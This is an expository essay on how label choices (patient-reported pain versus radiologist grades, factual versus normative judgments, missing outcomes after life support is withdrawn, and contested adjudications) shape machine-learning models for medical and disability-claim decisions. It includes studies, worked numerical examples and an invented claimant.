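A later study in a different population also found that the mismatch between pain and X-ray differs by race. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used medical records from Emory, a US health system, to sort 20,030 patients into three groups by age, X-ray severity, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 39% of the sample but 54% of the group whose pain was out of proportion to the X-ray. This group was also less likely to get a knee replacement than the group with the most advanced arthritis, even after adjustment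 for severity and pain. The study did not test whether the X-rays contained further information about pain, and its Kellgren-Lawrence grades came from a deep-learning model, which would also miss anything the grading system misses.

Developers still build models that reproduce the radiologist's grade, including *Knee-xRAI* and *ClinNet*, both from 2026. Such models can also reproduce the habits of the people who labelled the images. In *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases* (2024), Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues flipped X-rays so that left knees looked like right knees. An approved commercial tool gave inconsistent grades for 13.6% of a clinical cohort of 8,273 patients, though its accuracy on a smaller test set did not differ significantly from that of senior radiologists.

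These tools make readers more consistent. RSNA describes a study in which 11 radiologists and orthopaedic specialists agreed more closely on 225 X-rays when they had AI assistance. Patients and insurers benefit if approval for surgery no longer depends on who reads the film. However, a patient with severe pain and a grade 1 knee would then be refused surgery whoever read the film. The 2021 researchers estimated the effect of basing eligibility for surgery on severe pain plus a severe network score, instead of severe pain plus grade 3 or 4. With the same total number of knees rated as severe, the share of Black participants' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. This was a simulation, and nobody has shown that the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

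### When the patient has a stake in the answer

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends training medical models on objective outcomes or on what patients report, such as pain, rather than only on agreement with clinicians. Insurers and employers have an obvious reason to object to training compensation models on reported pain, since a claimant who reports more pain may get more money. Participants in the Osteoarthritis Initiative were answering a research questionnaire, and no benefit depended on their answers.

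Pain reports also vary for other reasons. Two people with the same sensation may choose different numbers, and a worker who fears dismissal may understate the pain. Hill and colleagues note that a person's score on this questionnaire must change by at least 20 points before the change clearly exceeds measurement error. Random errors of this kind, like the noise in disability surveys, mostly cancel out in training, but errors that depend on a claimant's interests may not.

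Linking the reports to X-rays gives some protection against exaggeration, because the trained network scores a claim from the image alone. A claimant can't get a worse score by describing the pain more dramatically, and one exaggerated report among thousands in the training data would have almost no effect. The claimant's lawyer could still order several X-rays and submit the most favourable one, as in the black lung cases, but that is a problem with how evidence is selected, not with the label.

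The effect of exaggeration depends on who exaggerates and by how much. Suppose every claimant reports a score 10 points worse than the truth. The network's predictions would all be 10 points too severe, but it would still rank the knees correctly, and an agency that knew the size of the error could adjust its cut-off. Now suppose only people in heavy jobs add the 10 points, because they have fewer alternatives if the claim fails. If years of heavy work leave visible marks on the knee, the network would learn to predict extra pain from those marks. It would then overstate the pain of honest claimants with the same marks too, and employers would bear the cost. If workers in heavy jobs instead hid their pain to keep working, the network would understate the pain of claimants with such knees.

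Ignoring the claimant's own account would also cause errors. The network explains 16% of the variation in reported pain, so its typical prediction error is 16.2 × √0.84 = 14.8 points, and two people with the same network score would typically differ by about 21 points in reported pain. The network would rate a claimant with severe pain and an ordinary X-ray as healthy. An adjudicator could reasonably use a severe score to support a claim, but a mild score would be weak evidence against one.

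Even a perfect prediction of a claimant's pain would not establish whether work caused the condition or whether the claimant could do a desk job despite the pain.

### What a trial on claimants would have to measure

A trial would first need to measure how a financial stake changes pain reports. Researchers could ask claimants about their pain twice, once for the claim and once in a confidential interview whose answers the agency would never see. Some claimants might not trust the promise of confidentiality or might repeat their first answer to be consistent, so it would be better to hold the confidential interview before they file. The average difference would show how much claimants exaggerate or understate their pain. The researchers would also have to check whether the difference varied with occupation, race or visible features of the knee, because a network can learn errors that follow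 such patterns.

They would then need outcomes that don't rely on the claimant's word, such as supervised tests of walking and climbing stairs, or improvement after treatment. These are imperfect reference standards, because physical tests depend on effort, which a claimant may also have reason to hold back, and people's treatment depends partly on their Kellgren-Lawrence grade. Still, if several such measures agreed with the network where it disagreed with the radiologist, that would be much stronger evidence than a pain score alone. The claimants should come from clinics that contributed no training data.

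Finally, the trial would have to test how the network's score affects decisions. The agency could show the score to adjudicators for a random half of the claims, then compare allowance rates and the results of later appeals. The researchers would need to report results separately for people with severe reported pain and a mild score, because an overall rate could hide harm to them. If adjudicators took a mild score as proof of exaggeration, these claimants would do worse than they had under the radiologist's grade.

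## The rule-violation experiment: asking for facts and asking for a verdict

The knee researchers changed their labels by asking patients instead of radiologists. Labels can also change when the same kind of people look at the same items and only the question differs. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (*Science Advances*, 2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues asked one group whether an item had the features that a rule forbids and another group whether the item broke the rule. The first group's factual answers implied more violations than the second group found.

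The experiment used photographs and online comments, not injury or disability claims, so anything it suggests about claims is an inference.

### Two questions about the same dog

In one of the four datasets, participants saw photographs of dogs. The factual group, who knew nothing about a rule, answered three yes-or-no questions: is the dog large, is it badly groomed, and does it look aggressive? The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation, and the result is a *factual label*. The other group read an apartment building's rule against dogs with any of those features, said whether the dog broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Their verdict is a *normative label*. The rule depends only on the three features, so the two methods should give the same result.

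Each dataset had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition, giving 40,000 judgments per condition. The labellers were 3,373 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Nobody answered both versions of the question for the same dataset.

| Dataset | Any one of these breaks the rule | Extra violations from factual labels |
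|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meal | High sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pet | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comment | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

The gap was larger for items that people found hard to judge. Of all the meals, 38% received significantly different labels under the two conditions. Among meals where at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest, 63% did. Only 3.5% of comments overall received significantly different labels, which is no more than a test at the 5% level could produce by chance. The labels for comments therefore differed slightly on average, but there is little reason to think that any particular comment would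 get a different label.

People who were thinking about a rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Small shifts add up when any one feature is enough for a violation. Suppose a labeller has a 20% chance of ticking each of three doubtful features, independently. The chance of at least one tick is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. If thinking about the rule lowers each chance by five points, to 15%, the chance of at least one tick falls by ten points, to 1 − 0.85³ = 39%.

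### Leniency and context

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they deliver a verdict. A wrong factual answer only misdescribes a dog, but a wrong verdict could harm its owner. Suppose a wrongful finding of violation costs *F* and a missed violation costs *M*. Someone who thinks a violation has probability *p*, and wants to keep the expected cost down, should say "violation" only when

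*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wrongful finding and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful finding is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. A person who is 60% sure that a dog is aggressive would then tick "aggressive" on the factual form but let the dog stay in the building.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. Balagopalan called leniency one hypothesis in MIT News' *Study* (2023).

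Another possible explanation for the gap is that people who know the rule also know the context. "High skin exposure" may mean something different in an office than on a beach. The researchers therefore gave a third group the factual questions with a short description of the setting, such as whether a dog would suit small indoor spaces. The added context did not close the gap. It made no significant difference to the factual labels in the Meal and Pet datasets, and for comments it increased the share of items on which factual and normative labels differed.

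A single sentence of context therefore doesn't explain the gap. But verdicts can also reflect a rule's purpose, which a list of features may leave out. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about cases such as a blind man who takes a well-trained guide dog into a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign meant to keep out unruly pets. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken it, whereas a factual label would record only that a dog was present.

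### What the models learned

The researchers trained one set of models on the factual labels and another on the normative labels, then tested how well each set predicted normative labels for new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found more violations where people had found none. Corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data, would have reduced accuracy by about as much.

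A larger language model made up for only part of this. On the comments, it raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over the smaller model when both learned from factual labels, whereas keeping the smaller model and switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

The test favoured the models trained on normative labels because it used the same kind of label. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such systems are meant to reproduce people's judgments about violations. A developer who believed that applying the rule to the factual answers gave the correct result would count the extra verdicts of "no violation" as human errors. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable, but not which of them is right about a particular dog.

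### A claimant who can sit for six hours

Walter Nowak is an invented claimant aged 56 who left school at 16 and worked as a roofer until he hurt his back. He applies for US Social Security disability benefits, and his physician fills in a form about what he can still do. On one edition of such a form, *Medical Statement of Ability to Do Work-Related Activities (Physical)* (2009), physicians mark how many hours, from one to eight, a patient can sit, stand and walk in a working day. Nowak's physician marks six hours of sitting and two of standing. Suppose both answers are exactly right.

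At step five, the adjudicator has to answer the broader question of whether any real job remains for Nowak, even if no employer would hire him. The Social Security Administration's application form, *Disability Report-Adult* (2015), tells claimants that they qualify if they are "unable to do any kind of work" for which they are suited.

Age matters to that decision, since the Social Security Administration treats applicants aged 54 and 55 differently. But in the 2015 edition of its form for physicians, *Medical Source Statement of Ability to Do Work-Related Activities (Physical)*, the agency tells them to leave age out of their assessment. That is sensible, because otherwise the physician and the adjudicator might both count it. It also means that a 35-year-old roofer with the same back condition as Nowak would get the same ticks, even though under the agency's rules the adjudicator would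 normally allow Nowak's claim and deny the younger man's.

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict from medical notes which boxes physicians tick, and an agency treats "can sit for six hours" as "can work". Even if the model predicts every tick correctly, both roofers get the same answer, and it is wrong for one of them. More medical notes wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't medical.

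Separate ticks can also hide how limitations combine. The agency is interested in whether someone can work on a regular basis, which the Social Security Administration defines as eight hours a day, five days a week, or an equivalent schedule. Suppose a job needs five abilities and Nowak has each of them on 95% of days, so his physician reasonably ticks all five. If his bad days for each ability always coincide, he misses one working day in 20 and is a fairly reliable worker. If they fall independently, he can do the whole job on only 0.95⁵ = 77% of days and misses more than one day a week, which few employers would accept. The physician's ticks would be the same in both cases.

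These problems come from missing facts, and adding Nowak's age, schooling, work history and pattern of bad days to the input would solve them. In the experiment, the rule used only the three features, yet people still answered differently depending on whether they were asked for facts or for a verdict. Similarly, a physician who is unsure whether Nowak can sit for five hours or six might choose differently on a research questionnaire than on a form that decides his income.

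### Which way the error would run

Factual labels would not necessarily make a disability model too harsh. In the experiment, a "yes" always counted against the person or thing being judged. In a disability claim, "yes, he can sit for six hours" counts against Nowak, but "yes, he is disabled" helps him, and mistakes harm different people.

An adjudicator who thinks wrongly denying a disabled person is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone who can work would allow claims when the probability of disability is above 33%. An adjudicator who thinks wrongly paying is twice as bad would require a probability above 67%. A model that had the facts right but used a 50% threshold would look harsh compared with the first adjudicator and generous compared with the second.

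The law may also forbid this kind of leniency. An adjudicator who gave either side in Anna Berg's claim extra benefit of the doubt would not be applying the "more probable than not" standard.

The labellers were also ordinary internet users, applying invented rules to items the researchers had picked because the items could plausibly break those rules. Among physicians and adjudicators, training and professional habits might shrink or reverse the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues told MIT News that they wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers, but no such study appears to have been published by late 2026.

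### The case for collecting only facts

An agency could still prefer factual labels because people can check them. A second examiner can watch Nowak sit, or look for the passage in his notes that supports the tick. When Desmet and colleagues had two people mark descriptions of mobility in medical notes, the two agreed closely. Verdicts on policy compliance can be much less consistent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports raw agreement of only 65% to 74% between people who judged whether AI agents had complied. It recommends turning each clause of the policy into a condition that a reviewer can check against individual events.

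Factual questions may also leave less room for prejudice. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues gave 127 law students rules with either a decent or an immoral purpose. For example, a family forbids touching anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to keep its race "pure". When the purpose was decent, defeating it raised students' agreement that the person had broken the rule by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. When the purpose was immoral, the difference was 0.35 points and could have been chance. The students' moral views had affected their answers to what looked like a question about the rule. This influence can protect a blind man with a guide dog, but it could also hurt a claimant whom an adjudicator dislikes. Low and Pistaferri found that examiners judge disabled women more able to work than similar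 men, which is a reason to take this danger seriously.

Balagopalan and colleagues reply that prejudice does not explain their gap, which was largest for meals and dogs. They add that supposedly factual labels can also be biased. Their example is a criminal-risk tool that used rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending, although the police do not arrest everyone who reoffends. They would rather collect new verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias. For disability claims, that could mean hiding the claimant's name and sex from the people who label the files. Collecting new verdicts would cost much more than reusing old decisions.

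People also disagree about whether a legal verdict that departs from the rule is a mistake. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 to decide which state's law governed a car accident, an exercise that 61 US federal judges had already done. GPT-5 always chose the answer that the experiment defined as legally correct, while the judges chose it 52% of the time. A developer who wanted the rule applied consistently would prefer GPT-5's answers. But Posner and Saran point out that some of the judges may have been using discretion that the law gave them, and that human departures from formal rules may help the law develop.

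### Language models as judges

Language models can also reach a different verdict when a developer splits a decision into parts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether each of 500 conversations with an AI assistant broke any of a set of rules. The models found fewer violations when they saw the whole set than when they judged each rule in a separate request. The two methods conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40% to 80% when there were 57. Requiring the models to go through the full list rule by rule made three of them more consistent and two less consistent.

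This resembles the human result but doesn't replicate it, because the models were answering a question about violations both times. It is still relevant to an agency that breaks a disability decision into small questions, because the model may answer them differently when it sees them together, even if the file stays the same.

Past cases can sway a model even with their verdicts removed. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each with three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 39 percentage points, though the largest models did not follow the recorded decisions this way. When the researchers showed only the facts, past cases that deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models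 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request. For example, hot water that ran out after ten minutes seemed minor next to a rental with no water. Nowak's back might likewise seem minor to a model that has read the files of people who can't sit up.

### Matching the label to the stage of the claim

Factual labels suit the stages where staff gather and organise evidence. A model can learn from them to find a scan result, detect a missing medical report, or pull out every passage about sitting and walking. Factual labels also suit measurements of what a claimant can do, if the form states the conditions (for how long, how often and with what pain) and several people rate at least some of the same claimants. The RELY psychiatrists disagreed about specific abilities, so a narrow question does not guarantee a reliable answer.

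Normative labels suit questions that combine facts with a legal standard, such as whether work contributed enough to a disease or whether any job remains that the claimant could do. Labelers need to know the rule, the standard of proof and the whole file. If adjudicators record the facts they accepted alongside each verdict, a reviewer can tell whether two adjudicators disagreed about how long Nowak can sit or about what work a 56-year-old roofer can do sitting down.

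## Recovery after cardiac arrest: models trained on different labels for the same patients

In the rule-violation experiment, the researchers could ask people about every photograph and comment. For some cardiac arrest patients, nobody can find out whether they would have recovered, because an earlier decision made that impossible to observe. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained ten models to predict recovery, each handling the missing outcomes differently. The models did equally well on patients with known outcomes but gave some of the other patients very different chances of recovery.

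### Why some outcomes are unknowable

More than 150,000 Americans a year enter the hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. Many arrive in a coma, and waking can take several days. If doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the doctors' prediction, even if the patient would have woken with more time. Outcomes like these are selective labels, because no one can observe whether the patient would have woken on life support, just as no one can observe whether people who received disability benefits would have worked without them.

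The study covered 2,676 patients at one US hospital. Doctors continued treatment for 1,026 of them, and the records show whether each one recovered, meaning they could follow spoken commands and left the hospital alive. Life support ended for the other 1,650 (62%), so whether they would have recovered is unknown.

The share of patients with a good outcome could vary widely depending on whether those with uncertain outcomes could have recovered. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar group of 2,391 patients. The share would be 26% if none of the patients with uncertain outcomes could have recovered, and 86% if all of them could have.

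### Ten ways to handle the missing answers

Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 specialists from several countries to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. Small groups reviewed each case by video call and asked questions. Each expert then independently rated the patient's chance of waking and surviving on a seven-level scale, from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Schoeffer and colleagues used the 1,428 cases with three ratings.

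All ten models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and learned from the same known outcomes. They differ only in how they use the patients whose life support ended. The table gives each model's *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who didn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the share of the 1,650 patients with unknown outcomes whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment.

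| Treatment of patients whose life support ended | AUC, known outcomes | At or below 1%, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to similar patients with known outcomes | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three expert ratings separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
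| Use the average rating | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most hopeful rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use the most hopeful rating, but only if all three experts put the chance at 1% or less or all put it above 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use only cases where all three put it at 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with more weight on similar patients with known outcomes | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The models' AUCs do not differ significantly. But if doctors withdrew treatment at the 1% threshold, they would do so for about 860 of the 1,650 patients using the model trained as if every past withdrawal was right, and for about ten using the model trained on the most hopeful ratings.

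Medical researchers very often assume that doctors were right to withdraw treatment, because the doctors were experienced. But a hospital that wants a model to improve on its doctors' decisions can't consistently assume that those decisions were perfect. Leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn avoids guessing whether they would have recovered, but the remaining patients were healthier in ways that affect recovery. Reweighting is meant to correct for this. If doctors continued treatment for one in five patients of some type, each patient whose treatment continued counts as five. This can't be done for types of patients whose treatment was always withdrawn, because none of them remain in the data.

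Even converting the ratings into numbers involved a choice. Schoeffer and colleagues used the upper end of each range, so a "very small chance" of 1% to 5% became 5%. If three experts choose "no chance", "trivial chance" (up to 1%) and "very small chance", the average label is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2%, which is above the threshold. With the lower ends, the same ratings would average (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.3%, which is below it.

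### Which patients got conflicting predictions

For 323 patients, or 19.6% of those with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model trained on the most hopeful ratings predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied outcomes from similar patients predicted under 5%. For another patient, the predictions of these two models also differed, but the model trained on the most hopeful ratings predicted the lower chance.

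The models ranked the patients in different orders, so their disagreement was not just a matter of some predicting better recoveries overall. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's.

Copying the most similar patient's outcome, one of the cruder methods, accounts for most of the widest disagreements. But two common methods also conflict. For 111 patients, the model that assumes withdrawals of treatment were right predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, while the model that leaves out patients whose treatment was withdrawn predicted more than 10%.

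Models trained on the same labels can still make different predictions for the same person. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore compared the two groups of patients. They found that the models' predictions differed less for patients with known outcomes than for patients with unknown outcomes, for whom nobody could check which model was right.

### Why an ordinary test set misses this

Suppose doctors continue treatment for every patient of type A and withdraw it from every patient of type B. Two models make identical predictions for type A, but one predicts no chance of recovery for type B and the other predicts a 40% chance. A test set of patients with known outcomes contains only type A, so the models get the same score however large the test set is.

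Real patients overlap more than this, but the test still covers only 38% of the people in the study. A model that was correct for 90% of the patients with known outcomes could be correct for between 35% and 96% of all 2,676.

To add the other patients to the test set, the developer has to choose labels for them, which is the original problem again. Whether the developer labels them all "no recovery" or uses the most hopeful expert's ratings, the model trained on the same kind of label will probably score best.

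### How far to trust the expert panel

The panel provides evidence missing from the hospital's records, but its members often disagreed. Elmer and colleagues report that all the experts put the chance of recovery below 1% in 36% of 1,431 cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the other 48%, some experts put it below 1% and others put it at 1% or more. The cases include 564 patients who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. These patients were included because doctors may have limited their treatment too.

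Much of the disagreement between experts seems to have been stable. Elmer and colleagues gave experts 34 of their old cases again at least a year later, without telling them, and the median change was zero levels, but different experts were at least two levels apart in 46% of cases. The RELY studies could not make this comparison. The median of zero is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because many ratings were at the bottom of the scale, where an expert can easily give the same answer twice.

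The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts their outcomes. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no estimate fell below the 25% to 50% category. The experts could therefore recognise patients who recovered with treatment, but this doesn't establish that they could recognise patients who would have recovered if doctors had continued treatment.

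Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the experts knew the other patients had died, and that they had developed their judgment without feedback on such cases. If doctors everywhere withdraw life support after a certain test result, no expert will ever have seen a patient with that result recover. Three independent ratings of "no chance" could then all contain the same mistake, just as the employer's two X-ray readers missed the same cases.

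Hospitals where law or custom rules out withdrawing life support could provide some outside evidence. But doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they consider hopeless, so the patients' outcomes wouldn't settle the question either.

### Finding agreement when each case has one decision

The panel took more than 1,000 hours of experts' time, which few organisations could spare. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a less time-consuming method that uses ordinary records, with one decision per case, to infer where experts would agree. They tested it on records of calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

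A hotline worker decides whether a call needs an investigation. The county's screening model learned to predict whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. Removal is an incomplete measure of danger, because an investigator may find a child at serious risk and make the home safe without removing the child. The call would then get the same label as a false alarm.

The method combines the two sources of labels:

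1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions, and select the calls where it is nearly certain what a worker would decide.
2. Estimate how much each worker's past decisions contributed to each of those predictions.
3. If many workers' decisions push a prediction in the same direction, treat the workers as consistent and use the expert decision as the label.
4. Use the observed outcome as the label for other calls, then train the final model on the combined labels.

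The second step relies on *influence functions*, which estimate how a prediction would change if some of the training data counted for slightly more:

influence of worker *h* = ∂*p* / ∂*w*ₕ

Here *p* is the predicted probability of an investigation, and *w*ₕ is the weight given to worker *h*'s decisions in training. The calculation avoids retraining the model for every worker.

This step matters because a confident prediction can reflect one person's habits. Suppose ten workers handle one type of call, and each investigates nearly every one. Another type comes in mostly at night, when a single worker answers and always investigates. A model will confidently predict an investigation for both types. Many workers each have a small influence on the first prediction, all in the same direction, but nearly all the influence on the second comes from the night worker, so there is no evidence that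 others would agree.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found high-risk calls whose danger the workers had considered but the outcome labels did not fully capture. Their method significantly improved *precision* on these cases, so a larger share of the calls the model flagged were truly high-risk. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2025, they report that the method predicted better than using outcomes or expert decisions alone, both for the hotline and in simulations of clinical decisions. The simulations are easier to interpret because the researchers set the true answer, whereas no hotline record fully captures how much danger a child was in.

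### When consistent experts are wrong

If every worker is too quick to suspect the same kind of family, their decisions will be consistent, and the method will train the final model on their prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this by simulating experts with a shared bias, including a case where the method fails. They also propose checking demographic parity, that is, comparing how often different groups receive the same answer, and they break down the hotline results by race.

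These checks can reveal a suspicious pattern but not its cause. If workers consistently investigate 30% of calls about one group and 15% about another, the reason could be prejudice or a real difference in the calls. A comparison by race might also miss a shared mistake about a medical condition.

Whether outcomes can expose an error that experts share depends on what the experts decided. A county can see that its workers are wrong to always investigate a certain type of call, because investigators keep finding nothing wrong. But if workers always dismiss a type of call, no investigation follows and the mistake stays hidden. A mistake also stays hidden when doctors always withdraw life support from a certain type of patient, because no one can observe whether those patients would have recovered. Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence when the agreed decision prevents anyone from observing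 the outcome, which is also when a developer most needs a substitute for it.

A developer who uses only cases where the experts agree must still choose which of those cases to include. Schoeffer and colleagues included this approach among their ten. When they used only cases where all three experts put the chance of recovery at 1% or less, the model's estimate was also 1% or less for 43.9% of the patients with unknown outcomes. When they added cases where all three put it above 1%, that share fell to 10.9%, a difference of about 540 patients. The two models' AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.924 and 0.926.

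### From recovery to work incapacity

A developer who trains a model on disability claims faces similar choices about refusals that nobody appealed. The developer could leave them out, assume they were right, give them the outcomes of similar claims that a judge decided, or ask a panel to assess them. Models trained in these different ways could score equally well on claims that a judge decided and still disagree about claimants who gave up after the first refusal.

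*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) reports on models trained on fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Steging and Zbiegień treated the rulings of the court's highest body, the 17-judge Grand Chamber, as correct. Seven-judge panels had decided most of the cases, and nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on those. They compared nine ways of labelling the panel cases. In one case, the predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method, and they found no obvious reason for the difference.

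This is weaker evidence than the hospital study. The models were poor, and their average correlation with the outcomes of 34 Grand Chamber test cases ranged from −0.06 to 0.23. A developer could therefore have noticed differences in the scores, although 34 cases are too few to rank the methods reliably. Poor models also tend to give unstable predictions for individual cases.

The comparison with hospital patients has limits. Recovery is a physical event, so if two doctors disagree about whether a patient would have woken, at least one is wrong. But two physicians who disagree about whether Walter Nowak, the injured roofer, can work may both be right if they define suitable work differently. Chew and colleagues recommend checking whether labellers are measuring the same thing before treating their disagreement as error. For work incapacity, that means checking which legal definition each physician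 used before averaging their ratings.

Researchers also have to define recovery. Elmer and colleagues counted being conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, while many studies count it as a poor one. *Position* argues that researchers should report such choices and discuss how they affect the results. But once a hospital has chosen its definition, it can tell mostly by observation whether a treated patient meets it. An adjudicator who knows the legal definition of incapacity, by contrast, still has to judge which jobs a claimant could do.

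Disability agencies have an advantage over hospitals. No one can determine whether a patient who died would have woken, but most refused claimants are still alive, so an agency can examine them again, ask about their work and correct a mistaken refusal. A court or legislature can also settle what the law means by incapacity.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers predict something people can observe, such as how experts assessed similar cases, instead of an unknowable outcome. For a disability claim, the model's output might be that adjudicators allowed 40% of similar claims. An agency could check that figure against its records, but the adjudicator would still have to decide whether this claimant can work.

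## How to evaluate a model trained on contested decisions

If a reference standard is right about 80% of claims, a model that is right about every claim scores 80%, because it loses a mark wherever the reference standard is wrong. A model that has learned to repeat those wrong answers scores higher.

| Model | Claims it gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 80% |
| Repeats half of the reference standard's errors | 90% | 90% |
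| Repeats all of them | 80% | 100% |

An agency that chose the highest score would choose the model that makes the most mistakes.

A model can learn to repeat adjudicators' errors only if something in the file predicts them. If the errors are random, nothing in the file predicts them, and a model's expected score can't exceed 80%. If adjudicators habitually refuse one kind of valid claim, a model can learn that pattern and score higher. A score well above 80% therefore suggests that the model repeats systematic errors or that its input reveals the decision.

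An agency doesn't know how often its reference standard is right, but it can make a rough estimate by having two adjudicators decide the same claims. If each is right with probability *r* and their errors are independent, then

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²,

because they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Agreement on 68% of claims implies that each is right about 80% of the time. Adjudicators who share mistakes agree more often, so for them the estimate comes out too high.

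In medicine, a reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, as Mermel notes in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021). That method can still give unstable answers. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two panels of three dermatologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 71% of cases, compared with 58% for two individual dermatologists. A model that perfectly reproduced one panel's main diagnoses would score 71% against the other panel.

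When the reference answers are very uncertain, a test may not distinguish an expert from someone who answers at random, according to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). If the reference answers were right about only 55% of close claims, an expert who makes no mistakes would score 55% on them and a coin toss would score 50%. A test of 100 such claims would be too small to tell the two apart reliably.

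### An audit of 200 claims

Suppose an agency's adjudicators and a panel chosen by claimants' representatives separately decide the same 200 claims. They agree on 140 and differ on 60. A model trained on the agency's past decisions then decides all 200.

| Claims | Number | Model matches the agency | Model matches the claimants' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 140 | 133 | 133 |
| Disputed | 60 | 50 | 10 |
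| All | 200 | 183 (91.5%) | 143 (71.5%) |

The model scores 91.5% if the agency grades it against its own answers and 71.5% if it uses the other side's. The difference comes entirely from the disputed claims, because the model matches both sides equally often on the rest. Its answer matches the agency's in 50 of the 60 disputes, or 83%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 91%, so the model clearly favours the agency, but with only 60 disputes, how strongly is uncertain.

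An even split would not prove that the model was fair. A model that took each side 30 times would score 81.5% against both, but so, on average, would one that tossed a coin for every dispute. If the agency were right about 50 of the disputed claims, an even split would mean at least 20 wrong answers. The model could also split evenly by siding with the agency on every mental illness claim and with claimants on every back claim.

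Whether 83% is too high depends on how often the agency is right in these disputes, and the two sets of answers cannot show that. For medical disputes, the agency could pick 20 of the 60 at random and have physicians with no ties to either side examine the claimants without knowing what anyone had decided, much like the blinded readings of chest X-rays. If these physicians supported the agency in 17 of the 20, 83% would look reasonable. If they supported it in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of disputes in which they would support the agency would be about 30% to 70%. Since 83% is above that range, the model would be favouring the agency more than the evidence supports.

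The agency should also compare the answers claim by claim, since a model can get the overall proportion right but pick the wrong claims. It should send the physicians some of the 140 agreed claims too, because both sides can make the same mistake. A dispute about what the law means by "unable to work" needs a ruling, because no examination will settle it.

### Credit in proportion to expert opinion

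Some scoring methods keep every expert's answer instead of choosing one answer per case. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) tested models that identify skin conditions from photographs. For each patient, several dermatologists had selected the conditions they thought possible from 419 options and ranked them by likelihood. Earlier tests had merged these lists into one top diagnosis and treated it as the truth.

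Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities that would each be consistent with the dermatologists' lists. Each set has a top diagnosis. A model that may name several conditions gets this score:

uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = average over cases of (share of sets whose top diagnosis is among the model's answers)

Six dermatologists looking at one photograph leaned towards either hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A model that included hemangioma but not melanoma among its three answers scored 0.70 for this case, and one that included both scored 1. The score also depends on the statistical model of how dermatologists form their lists of diagnoses, and a different one lowered the 0.70 to 0.52.

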